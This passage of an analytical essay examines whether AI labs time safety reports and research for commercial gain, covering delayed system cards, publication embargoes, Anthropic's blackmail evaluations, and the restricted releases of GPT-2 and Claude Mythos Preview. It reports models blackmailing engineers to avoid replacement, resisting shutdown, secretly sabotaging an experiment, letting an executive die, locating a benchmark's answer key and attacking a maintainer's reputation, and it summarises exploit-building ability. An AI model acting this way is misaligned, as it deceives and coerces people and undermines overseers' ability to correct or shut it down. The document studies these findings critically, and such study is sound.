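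OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and its most capable models, o3 and o4-mini, two days apart in April 2025, but published a safety report only for o3 and o4-mini. If OpenAI published reports out of duty or routine, GPT-4.1 should have had one too, even a short one. A lab short of testers might reasonably put its effort into its strongest models, but a lab that wanted publicity would do the same.

Around this time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Georgetown Law lists the cut among moves that worried safety experts that spring. Faster testing isn't necessarily worse, since a lab can automate much of the work, but after GPT-4o it is hard to believe that efficiency was the only reason. OpenAI also revised its safety framework that April, and Kahn and Nolan report that the company would now consider releasing a model with a "critical" level of risk if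 a competitor had already released a similar one. Some specialists praised OpenAI for being open about this, but the change made a rival's launch an official reason to accept more risk.

Most of these delays look more like haste than concealment. The labs treated the launch date as fixed and let the safety report wait. Commercial pressure is a good explanation for that priority, but it doesn't show that anyone chose the late report's publication date for its effect. Publishing 22 days after a launch has no obvious advantage, and in Google's case the delay led to weeks of bad press that a short model card on launch day would probably have avoided.

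### Google DeepMind's embargo

Research that a lab never publishes is much harder to study than a late system card, because anyone can compare the card's date with the model's release date.

On 1 April 2025, a week after the Gemini release, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and DeepMind could hold "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the lab publishing the Transformer paper today. That 2017 paper by Google researchers described the design that OpenAI later used for its GPT models.

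Most of this concerns methods for building better models. Any company might keep those from its competitors, and people who worry about the speed of AI progress could even welcome the secrecy. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, more or less confirmed the commercial motive in January 2026. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that companies could not share some work as openly as before because of "so much commercial pressure". He called this a shame but understandable, and added that slower progress "may be a good thing".

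The scientists' other claims bear more directly on safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports the claim that DeepMind held back research in which Google's own models did worse than others. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind sometimes blocked papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, so as not to seem hostile. If DeepMind were only trying to beat its rivals, it would have reason to publish those papers, since a flaw in ChatGPT could make Gemini more attractive. DeepMind may have feared that OpenAI would retaliate by publishing flaws in Gemini, or that customers would come to distrust all chatbots. Either way, blocking a paper left users of the flawed product uninformed.

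DeepMind responded that it still shared a great deal of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. According to ITdaily, the change dates from 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group.

A six-month embargo is itself strategic timing, since it gives Google time to sell a product based on an idea before competitors can read about it. But the embargo is a standing rule, and none of the scientists seems to have said that managers changed a particular paper's publication date to suit a launch.

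### Unpublished work at OpenAI

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's team on readiness for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He left in October 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes him as saying had "become too much". He explained that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. In the farewell post that Meyer quotes, he also wrote that people often dismiss warnings about AI "as hype when they come from industry", and that he expected to be more persuasive outside it.

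Meyer also recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company.

When Brundage left, his economic researchers moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four sources, that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as replacing jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left that September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes his farewell message, in which he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague had also left.

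Two facts make the accusation plausible, though neither shows that Chatterji's team suppressed a contrary result. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the executive in charge of OpenAI's political and public affairs, and Chatterji's team had recently published a finding that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Landymore's *Closed Book* describes a memo in which Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as point out problems. That reasonable-sounding standard could delay a warning indefinitely if nobody has a solution.

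Less testimony exists about safety research in the narrow sense. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that the company did more safety work than outsiders supposed, but left most of it unpublished and should publish more. A lack of staff may be part of the reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August 2024.

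### Good and bad reasons to withhold

A lab can have good reasons for not publishing. Attackers may learn from a paper how to get past a model's safeguards, and a paper on how people use a chatbot may draw on private conversations or a customer's confidential information. Many results are too minor to justify the weeks it takes to write them up. The commercial reasons are to keep useful ideas from rivals, avoid embarrassment, and avoid giving lawmakers an argument for regulation.

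The two kinds overlap. A better method for supervising a powerful model makes the model both safer and a better product, so a lab could keep the method secret for either reason. One way to separate them is to ask whether the lab would withhold a flattering result on the same grounds. Concerns about danger and confidentiality apply equally to good and bad news, whereas the DeepMind scientists describe a filter that caught comparisons unfavourable to Gemini. A forecast of job losses also wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A company might fairly demand more certainty before it publishes an alarming forecast, but it should then demand the same of a claim that its product saves everyone an hour a day.

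The evidence is thin. The many articles about DeepMind go back to one newspaper report, and those about OpenAI's economists to another. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) attributes the claim about protecting Gemini's reputation to just three former employees, and people who leave a company in frustration are not a fair sample of its staff. Testing for timing would also require the dates when a particular paper was finished and when the lab released it, and these accounts don't give them. They make it likely that commercial interests keep some research from the public, but how much of that research concerns safety, and how serious the findings are, is unknown.

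### Release-day reports in 2026

Google appears to have started publishing system cards on time fairly quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists when the company last updated each card, and a card last updated on launch day must have existed by then. This is true of the cards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August 2025, four weeks before the lawmakers' letter), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September 2026). The first two cards predate California's requirement, so the law did not force Google to publish them on time, although the criticism in April may have helped.

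Google announced Gemini 4 Argon for a restricted group of users on 30 September 2026 and last updated its model card on 13 October. The list doesn't show whether Google published an earlier version of the card at launch.

OpenAI was again publishing safety reports on release day by the time it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its system card on the same day, 9 June 2026. It is less clear how promptly xAI and Meta have published their reports in 2026, but a large lab that releases a new frontier model without a report now risks a penalty in California.

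California's law sets a deadline for the safety report but no minimum period for testing, so a lab can publish a report on release day and still have rushed the tests. Had the law applied to GPT-4o, OpenAI could probably have met the deadline by publishing a short summary on 13 May 2024, after the same rushed week of testing.

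## The Claude Opus 4 blackmail findings, May and June 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and published its system card the same day, which Google and OpenAI had both recently failed to do with new models. In one test described in the card, the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair unless the engineer dropped a plan to replace it. This test became the example critics cited most often of a frightening study timed to sell a product.

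About a month later, Anthropic published a separate study, *Agentic Misalignment*, in which other companies' models also resorted to blackmail. Only the first document came out with a product, and the two describe different set-ups and give different blackmail rates, but people often confuse them.

### The system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers the blackmail test in three paragraphs on page 28. Testers asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it company emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. They also told it in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work) to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

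Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs where the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic gave no figure for those runs. Earlier Claude models also used blackmail, but less often.

The testers did not tell the model to blackmail anyone, but they designed the scenario so that its only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement. The 84% blackmail rate describes its behaviour under that constraint. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. Across all its tests, Anthropic called extreme actions such as blackmail "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and concluded that the model's misbehaviour did not amount to a major new risk.

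### The June study

Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* on 20 June 2025. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes the method. The researchers told each model that its mission was to promote American industrial competitiveness and gave it control of an email account at a fictional company. From the emails, the model learned that the company was adopting a "global perspective", that an updated model would replace it immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. It also learned that the company's decision makers were unavailable and would not change their minds.

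The researchers counted a response as blackmail only if another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, classified it as blackmail and a text search found the right email address and threatening words.

They tested 16 models from seven developers, and seven of the models were Anthropic's own. The table combines the main rates from *Good Models, Bad Choices* and Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025) with three results that iAfrica reported from modified tests.

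| Developer | Model | Blackmail rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Main |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | Main |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | Main |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 80% | Main |
| xAI | Grok 3 Beta | 80% | Main |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | Main |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 12% | Modified |
| OpenAI | o3 | 9% | Modified |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 1% | Modified |

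The researchers left o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because these models misread the prompts and invented details. Their low blackmail rates may reflect better training, but the two models were given a different test from the other models.

When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their missions, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. This suggests that the threats caused the blackmail and knowing about the affair was not enough to cause it. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived", according to Nolan, and said the study as a whole had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm".

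### Two hundred attempts

About a year later, David Sacks attacked the research on television. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes him saying that the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a headline, and that blackmail was "really the only logical result" of the scenario.

Sacks gave no source for the number. In the system card, Anthropic mentions "dozens of task variants" across several tests of self-preservation. But *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post defending the June study on the day it was released, mentions hundreds of iterations, so his figure is plausible. He is certainly right that the researchers engineered the result, and they said so.

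Even if researchers revised the scenario until it worked, luck doesn't explain the result, because the finished version produced blackmail in most runs on models that four other companies had trained. Luck would explain it if they had run one unchanged test 200 times and reported the single hit. A large number of revisions does show that the behaviour was hard to find, which is a good reason not to read 96% as a forecast of what Claude would do in an office. The post suggests measuring that difficulty directly, by timing how long people need to elicit blackmail from a given model.

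The claim that blackmail was the only logical result is weaker. In 16% of the runs behind the system card's figure, Opus 4 didn't blackmail the engineer, and Llama 4 Maverick and o3 rarely resorted to blackmail in their modified tests.

Sacks also said that the AI was "not scheming" but following a kind of instruction, and some scholars have raised similar doubts. A scenario with an affair to exploit and a prompt about long-term goals could lead a model to continue the story as a thriller would. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to show that apes can learn language. It calls for fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions and less language that attributes mental states to models, though it does not dismiss the idea that models may scheme. The June study did include runs without threats as a control condition.

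*Agentic Misalignment* reports that Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real than when it treated it as a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only role-playing, but it isn't conclusive, because written reasoning isn't a reliable record of why a model acts. Even if the model were role-playing, its email would still threaten a real executive who received it.

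### Later models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on this evaluation, so the 2025 rates no longer describe the company's current models. This also weakens Sacks's point about logic, because these models faced the same kind of forced choice.

Anthropic attributed the problem mainly to gaps in its safety training. The training for Claude 4 had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, without examples of a model using tools such as email, so it failed to discourage habits the model had picked up earlier from what the company called "internet text that portrays AI as evil", Fortune (2026) reported.

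Training on good responses to scenarios nearly identical to the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasoning behind those responses reduced it to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. This is Anthropic's own account, but if it is right, the contrived test exposed a real weakness that the company could repair, and such a study is hard to call irresponsible.

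There is also reason for some caution about the perfect scores. Willison quotes the system card for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results from these scenarios because the model's responses often identified them as tests. The company did not trust the suite to predict the model's behavior in a real emergency. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, yet it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

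Outside tests support the same conclusion. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tested a prompting method meant to improve ethical reasoning, repeated two of the scenarios on models from several companies. Every model clearly refused to leak confidential files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, the models mostly refused or gave long answers that hit a length limit partway through what looked like a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. That seems right, because a published test is much less useful once developers can train against it.

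In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures and found several. In one simulation, an AI lab planned an experiment that the model under test objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. One other model acted covertly once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs, though they often intervened openly without permission. The researchers warn against using these rates to rank models, because they deliberately searched for failures and tailored some scenarios to particular models. Still, the broader problem of agents acting against their instructions evidently persisted after the original blackmail test.

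### Blackmail outside the laboratory

Sacks's second argument, according to Fox Business, was that a year had passed without a single example of such behaviour "in the wild". Taken narrowly, this still seemed true in December 2026, when there was no confirmed public case of a deployed model blackmailing someone to avoid replacement. But it does not contradict the study, because the researchers had said in 2025 that they knew of no real cases.

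The closest thing to a counterexample happened in February 2026, before Sacks spoke. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions on a computer.

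The agent attacked a real person's reputation to get its way, which is close enough to blackmail to make Sacks's statement misleading. It wasn't quite blackmail, because the agent published its attack instead of threatening to, and nobody was about to shut it down. It is unclear how far its human operator had encouraged such behaviour.

The lack of closer cases is weak evidence that the finding was false, because few companies in 2025 let a model read an executive's email and send messages without supervision. Anthropic has since trained its models against the behaviour. People also rarely publicize attempts to blackmail them. *Good Models, Bad Choices* is more optimistic, and argues that current safety training works under real conditions and that the study found corner cases.

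### Released with a product

The third argument, about timing, holds for the system card but not for the study, whose publication date would be a poor one for a sales pitch. Anthropic published the study 29 days after Opus 4 went on sale and 46 days before releasing its next model, Opus 4.1. The company's next funding round closed in September.

Anthropic may have had a defensive motive instead. After a month of headlines about Claude, it stood to gain from showing that rival models also resorted to blackmail, and Nolan describes this as the aim of the research. Whether other models did so was also the obvious next scientific question. But if Anthropic wanted to make Claude look good by comparison, it failed, because Opus 4 tied for the highest blackmail rate.

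The card is a harder case. Anthropic's safety framework required tests for weapons, hacking and autonomy before a release, but the blackmail result came from a broader "alignment assessment", which the company was publishing for the first time. No law required that assessment, so the company chose to include the result. But once it had the result, leaving it out of the card would have been concealment, and delaying it would have invited the criticism Google had just received.

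Critics have cited two other Anthropic publications as part of the pattern. One, apparently published on 6 March 2026, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the web-research test it was taking, BrowseComp, and found the answer key. The other, apparently published on 2 April 2026, described patterns inside a model that correspond to emotions.

| Publication | Date | Previous release | Next release or announcement |
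|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 system card | 22 May 2025 | Same day (Opus 4) | – |
| *Agentic Misalignment* | 20 June 2025 | 29 days before (Opus 4) | 46 days after (Opus 4.1) |
| Report on the answer key | 6 March 2026 | 17 days before (Sonnet 4.6) | 32 days after (Mythos Preview) |
| Paper on emotions | 2 April 2026 | 44 days before (Sonnet 4.6) | 5 days after (Mythos Preview) |

The content of the report on the answer key fits the promotion explanation, since it makes Opus 4.6 look resourceful. But the report came out 29 days after the model's release and cast doubt on one of the model's test scores.

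The paper on emotions has a more suspicious date, the week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but its content is less suited to promoting a release. Anthropic's researchers had returned to the blackmail scenario with an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, a model that was by then six months old. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes a "desperation" signal that rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. Anthropic may have wanted attention that week, but a study of an old model's desperation would be an odd way to advertise a new one.

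### Whether the card helped to sell Opus 4

The best reply to Sacks is that Anthropic seems to have received worse headlines for publishing the card than its rivals did for staying silent. The day after the launch, Axios published *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). Goldman reports a backlash on social media, where people were especially angry about tests in which the model had reported its users' wrongdoing to the authorities. Some said the results made them distrust both the model and the company. Google's late safety report had drawn milder criticism, with a governance expert using the words "meager" and "worrisome."

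Outside testers could still expose problems that rivals kept quiet about. OpenAI launched a website for its safety results the week Opus 4 was released. Within days, Palisade Research, an outside group, announced that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even after testers told it to allow the shutdown.

Michael Gerstenhaber, who led Anthropic's AI platform product, told Goldman before the launch that the company wanted to pressure other labs to be safer. That aim is commercial as well as public-spirited if it makes competitors bear the same costs, but Anthropic could pursue it without a blackmail story on launch day.

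Some of the card could have worked as advertising. Anthropic released Opus 4 under the third of its four safety levels, which it had never used before, because of concern about weapons. Axios reported that the company considered the model "so powerful" that it needed this level. But Anthropic had not determined that the model needed the stricter safeguards, only that it could not rule this out.

Other parts of the card are bad publicity that a company writing it as marketing would have left out. Anthropic disclosed that early versions of the model readily planned terrorist attacks when asked, and that staff had accidentally left out a relevant set of training data. It said it had largely fixed the obedience to harmful instructions before the launch. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early version schemed and deceived so often that it advised against deploying that version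 even inside the company.

Businesses had better reasons than fear to buy Opus 4. Fortune (2025) reported that Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 beat OpenAI's latest models on a software engineering test. The blackmail test, by contrast, concerned an assistant with access to company email, close to the kind of product Anthropic wanted businesses to trust. No public sales figures separate the effect of the card from the effect of the model's abilities. The card clearly did no lasting damage, since Anthropic's valuation rose from about $60 billion that month to $965 billion a year later. But the blackmail result probably cost Anthropic some sales, and if the card won any, the safety level is the more likely reason.

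## Models called too dangerous to release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and critics called both decisions hype. An alarming result in a system card may lose a lab a few customers, but withholding a finished model should lose it much more business, so it looks like a sign that the lab's concern is sincere. Withholding a model can also make it famous before anyone can buy it.

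### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage of text in fluent prose. It released a version less than a tenth of the full model's size but withheld the full model, worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted it might be wrong, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

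OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after announcing it (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

Critics immediately accused OpenAI of hype. It had briefed reporters before the announcement, and other researchers couldn't check its claims without the model. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, said OpenAI was spreading fear and obstructing science.

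OpenAI was also trying to raise money in those months. On 11 March, 25 days after the announcement, the non-profit created a company that could take money from investors and pay them up to 100 times what they put in. On 22 July Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion. GPT-2's fame probably helped attract investment, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI timed the announcement or releases for its investors' benefit. The August release came six months after the announcement, which was when OpenAI had promised to return to the subject. OpenAI had no commercial product until 2020, so it lost no sales by holding GPT-2 back, and the decision is only weak evidence that it was sincere.

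In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had learned that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Its detector recognized about 95% of the model's output, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on. In August two graduate students had announced that they had rebuilt the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing. Anyone could download a similar model during the last eleven weeks that OpenAI withheld its own.

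GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi still thinks the caution was reasonable, because OpenAI did not know what the model could do or what effects easily generated text would have. Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview was much more specific and therefore easier to check.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. According to the system card, staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026. On the same day, the company published the version of its scaling policy that dropped the pledge to pause. No public evidence shows whether the two events were connected.

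The public first heard of Claude Mythos Preview in March, when Fortune reported on a data leak that revealed the model, so Anthropic didn't choose the date of the first headlines. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, with a system card and a plan for limited access.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also turn flaws into working attacks, called exploits. Given the same flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 built an exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview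 did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

Anthropic states in a footnote to the card that its scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model. The company judged the risk of catastrophe "low" and called Mythos Preview the best-behaved model it had trained. California's law probably did require a safety report even for this limited release, which can explain why Anthropic published the card, but no rule required the company to limit the release.

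Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of access. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All participants could use the model only for security work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits were used up, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

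Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had also invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. A programme to secure the world's software could hardly leave them out, since they make so much of it, even if their investments make the relationship look too close.

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output, and it planned to try those safeguards first on a weaker model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that when a user asks about a high-risk subject in biology or cybersecurity, the safeguards block Fable's answer and the weaker Opus 4.8 usually replies instead. Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions ran on Fable alone. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos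 5 on the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | | Anthropic closes a $30 billion round |
| 24 February | Staff start using an early version of Mythos | |
| March | A leak reveals the model | |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | |
| May | | Investors value Anthropic at $965 billion in a $65 billion round |
| 1 June | | Anthropic says it has filed a confidential draft S-1 |
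| About the same time | Anthropic expands Glasswing to more than 200 institutions | |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners | |

The public release came 63 days after the announcement and 105 days after staff first used the model.

### The charge of marketing

Altman called Anthropic's conduct "fear-based marketing". He runs OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, and was already chief executive for most of GPT-2's staged release. In September 2026 OpenAI limited the full hacking ability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers. Altman could still be right about Mythos, but OpenAI's own restrictions suggest that he would not call every restricted release marketing.

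One version of the charge is that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview so that it could charge more. According to Nolan, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview's price was therefore five times that of Opus 4.8. Nine weeks after announcing that price, Anthropic was offering its partners the newer Mythos 5 for 60% less. Either Mythos 5 was much cheaper to run or part of the April price was a premium for exclusivity, and outsiders can't tell which. The credits weaken the charge, because early partners could do a lot of work before they paid anything.

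Another version concerns the stock market. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* calls the programme Anthropic's "IPO story" and says the timing of the S-1 was not a coincidence. Its evidence is that the expansion, the $65 billion round and the filing became public at about the same time. Anthropic could have expanded the programme in almost any week, so the date of the expansion does look more convenient than 7 April, which came soon after a leak. But a busy company's announcements can coincide by chance, and the article offers no record of how Anthropic chose the date.

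The most serious challenge was technical and came from AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding security flaws. It asked whether Anthropic had needed an unreleased model to produce its showcase results. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the code containing the flaws to eight small, cheap models, most of which anyone could download. All eight found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that had been one of Anthropic's leading examples, including the cheapest model, which cost 11 cents per million tokens. The flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder. One of the eight worked out the whole problem, and another declared the code secure.

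This test has two weaknesses. The researchers had already picked out the right piece of code, which is a large part of the work in a system with millions of lines. The models also raised false alarms. When AISLE showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only one correctly classified it as safe every time, and three were wrong every time. Fort published these results himself after a reader raised the problem, and he argues that a good system around the model can filter out the errors.

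*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many sceptics relied on AISLE's test and objects that the models had received very detailed hints. AISLE partly answered this objection in *System Over Model*, which reports that small models found the same FreeBSD flaw when the company's software searched the code without hand-picked extracts.

AISLE's results make it doubtful that defenders had to wait for Mythos to start finding old flaws, but they are much weaker evidence about attacks. The FreeBSD exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes of code, but the flaw left room for only about 300, so Mythos Preview split the code across 15 requests. None of AISLE's models proposed this, although some suggested other methods that nobody has tested. Fort agrees that this kind of engineering sets Mythos apart, and it was also Anthropic's greatest concern.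 *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons for the limited release. It was written six weeks after the announcement, but Anthropic had published the Firefox comparison on the first day, so Anthropic did not invent this reason to answer AISLE.

### Evidence that the danger was real

The best evidence of Mythos Preview's hacking ability comes from outside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had the model attack a simulated company network, and it completed the entire attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the first model to finish such an intrusion. The result shows that Anthropic didn't make the ability up, but not that the model could break into a well-guarded company, because the simulated network had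 no staff defending it.

Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. Even Sacks accepted that the cybersecurity findings were mostly real.

Anthropic also made some of its claims checkable. Carlini and colleagues could not describe most of the flaws because the software's makers had not yet fixed them, so they published hashes, which are short codes computed from the documents that describe the flaws. Once a document is published, anyone can recompute its hash to see whether the document has changed. Anthropic promised to publish each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. If it had invented thousands of flaws, others would be able to find out once the documents were published.

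The case for delay is that people repair software slowly. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. A public release without safeguards would have let attackers use the model to look for the unpatched ones.

But Anthropic did not wait for the repairs. Staff first had the model on 24 February, so nothing it found could have reached the 135-day limit by 9 June. Dianne Na Penn, who heads product management for Anthropic's research, told Nolan that the company released Fable 5 "now" because it had become more confident in its guardrails. This is consistent with the April plan, which also depended on safeguards. The safety of the June release therefore depended on the guardrails holding, and most of the repairs may not have been made yet.

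The restriction itself leaked. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement.

### Why equal access could favour attackers

*The Oracle's Gambit* uses a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker to argue that even when a model helps attackers and defenders equally, the order in which they get it matters a great deal.

After finding a flaw, the defender must write, test and ship a patch, then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or take apart a published patch to see what it repaired. In the game, each side attempts one step a week. Shipping a tested patch always succeeds, and every other attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model available to that side.

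If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance of discovering a flaw at 0.22 with Opus 4.6 and 0.31 with Mythos Preview. For building an exploit, the chances are 0.14 and 0.26. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and ignoring attacks based on the patch, gives these averages:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
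|---|---|---|
| Nobody; both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

With the old model, the attacker finishes a week and a half before the defender. If both sides have the new model, that lead doubles to about three weeks, because the new model speeds up building exploits more than anything else. If only the defender has it, the defender finishes first. Even then, users take another nine weeks to install the patch, a figure based on how long software companies need to fix known flaws.

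The full game lets each side choose its next step knowing how far the other has got. When both sides move together from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale, and the defender is hardly any better off. If the attacker stays one generation behind, the frequency falls to 0.26.

In the game, the lab chooses how many weeks to withhold the model from the attacker to maximize the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay. To test how robust the result was, the researchers drew 150 sets of success rates at random from around their estimates for each of four successive upgrades, ending with the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and solved the game for each set. Giving the defender some head start was the lab's best choice in 80% of draws for the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and in 95% for the upgrade to Mythos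 Preview. The median head start in the Mythos case was 12 weeks for a single flaw. With two flaws to repair at once, the best head start in the main calculation was 24 weeks.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they appear because nobody measured the success rates. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 five roles, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and asked each to estimate the rates from published tests and the models' own system cards. The random draws reflect only how much the five roles disagreed. Since all five were the same language model, they could easily share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. The evidence they used also included Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, so the company's own claims contributed to the conclusion that Mythos was the clearest case for early access.

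The cost of delay is also an assumption. The researchers had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which a limited head start could be best. They report that a head start was still best for Mythos Preview across the costs they examined, but its ideal length changed with the cost. They warn against reading 168 days as a recommendation.

Two more of the game's assumptions matter for judging Anthropic. The first is that the lab values the defender's welfare for its own sake, so the result describes what a public-spirited lab should do and doesn't show whether a real lab is public-spirited. The second is that the restriction works perfectly, which Mythos Preview's did not. The argument about the extra steps doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though, and seems sound wherever repair is slower than attack.

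### When withholding delays defenders

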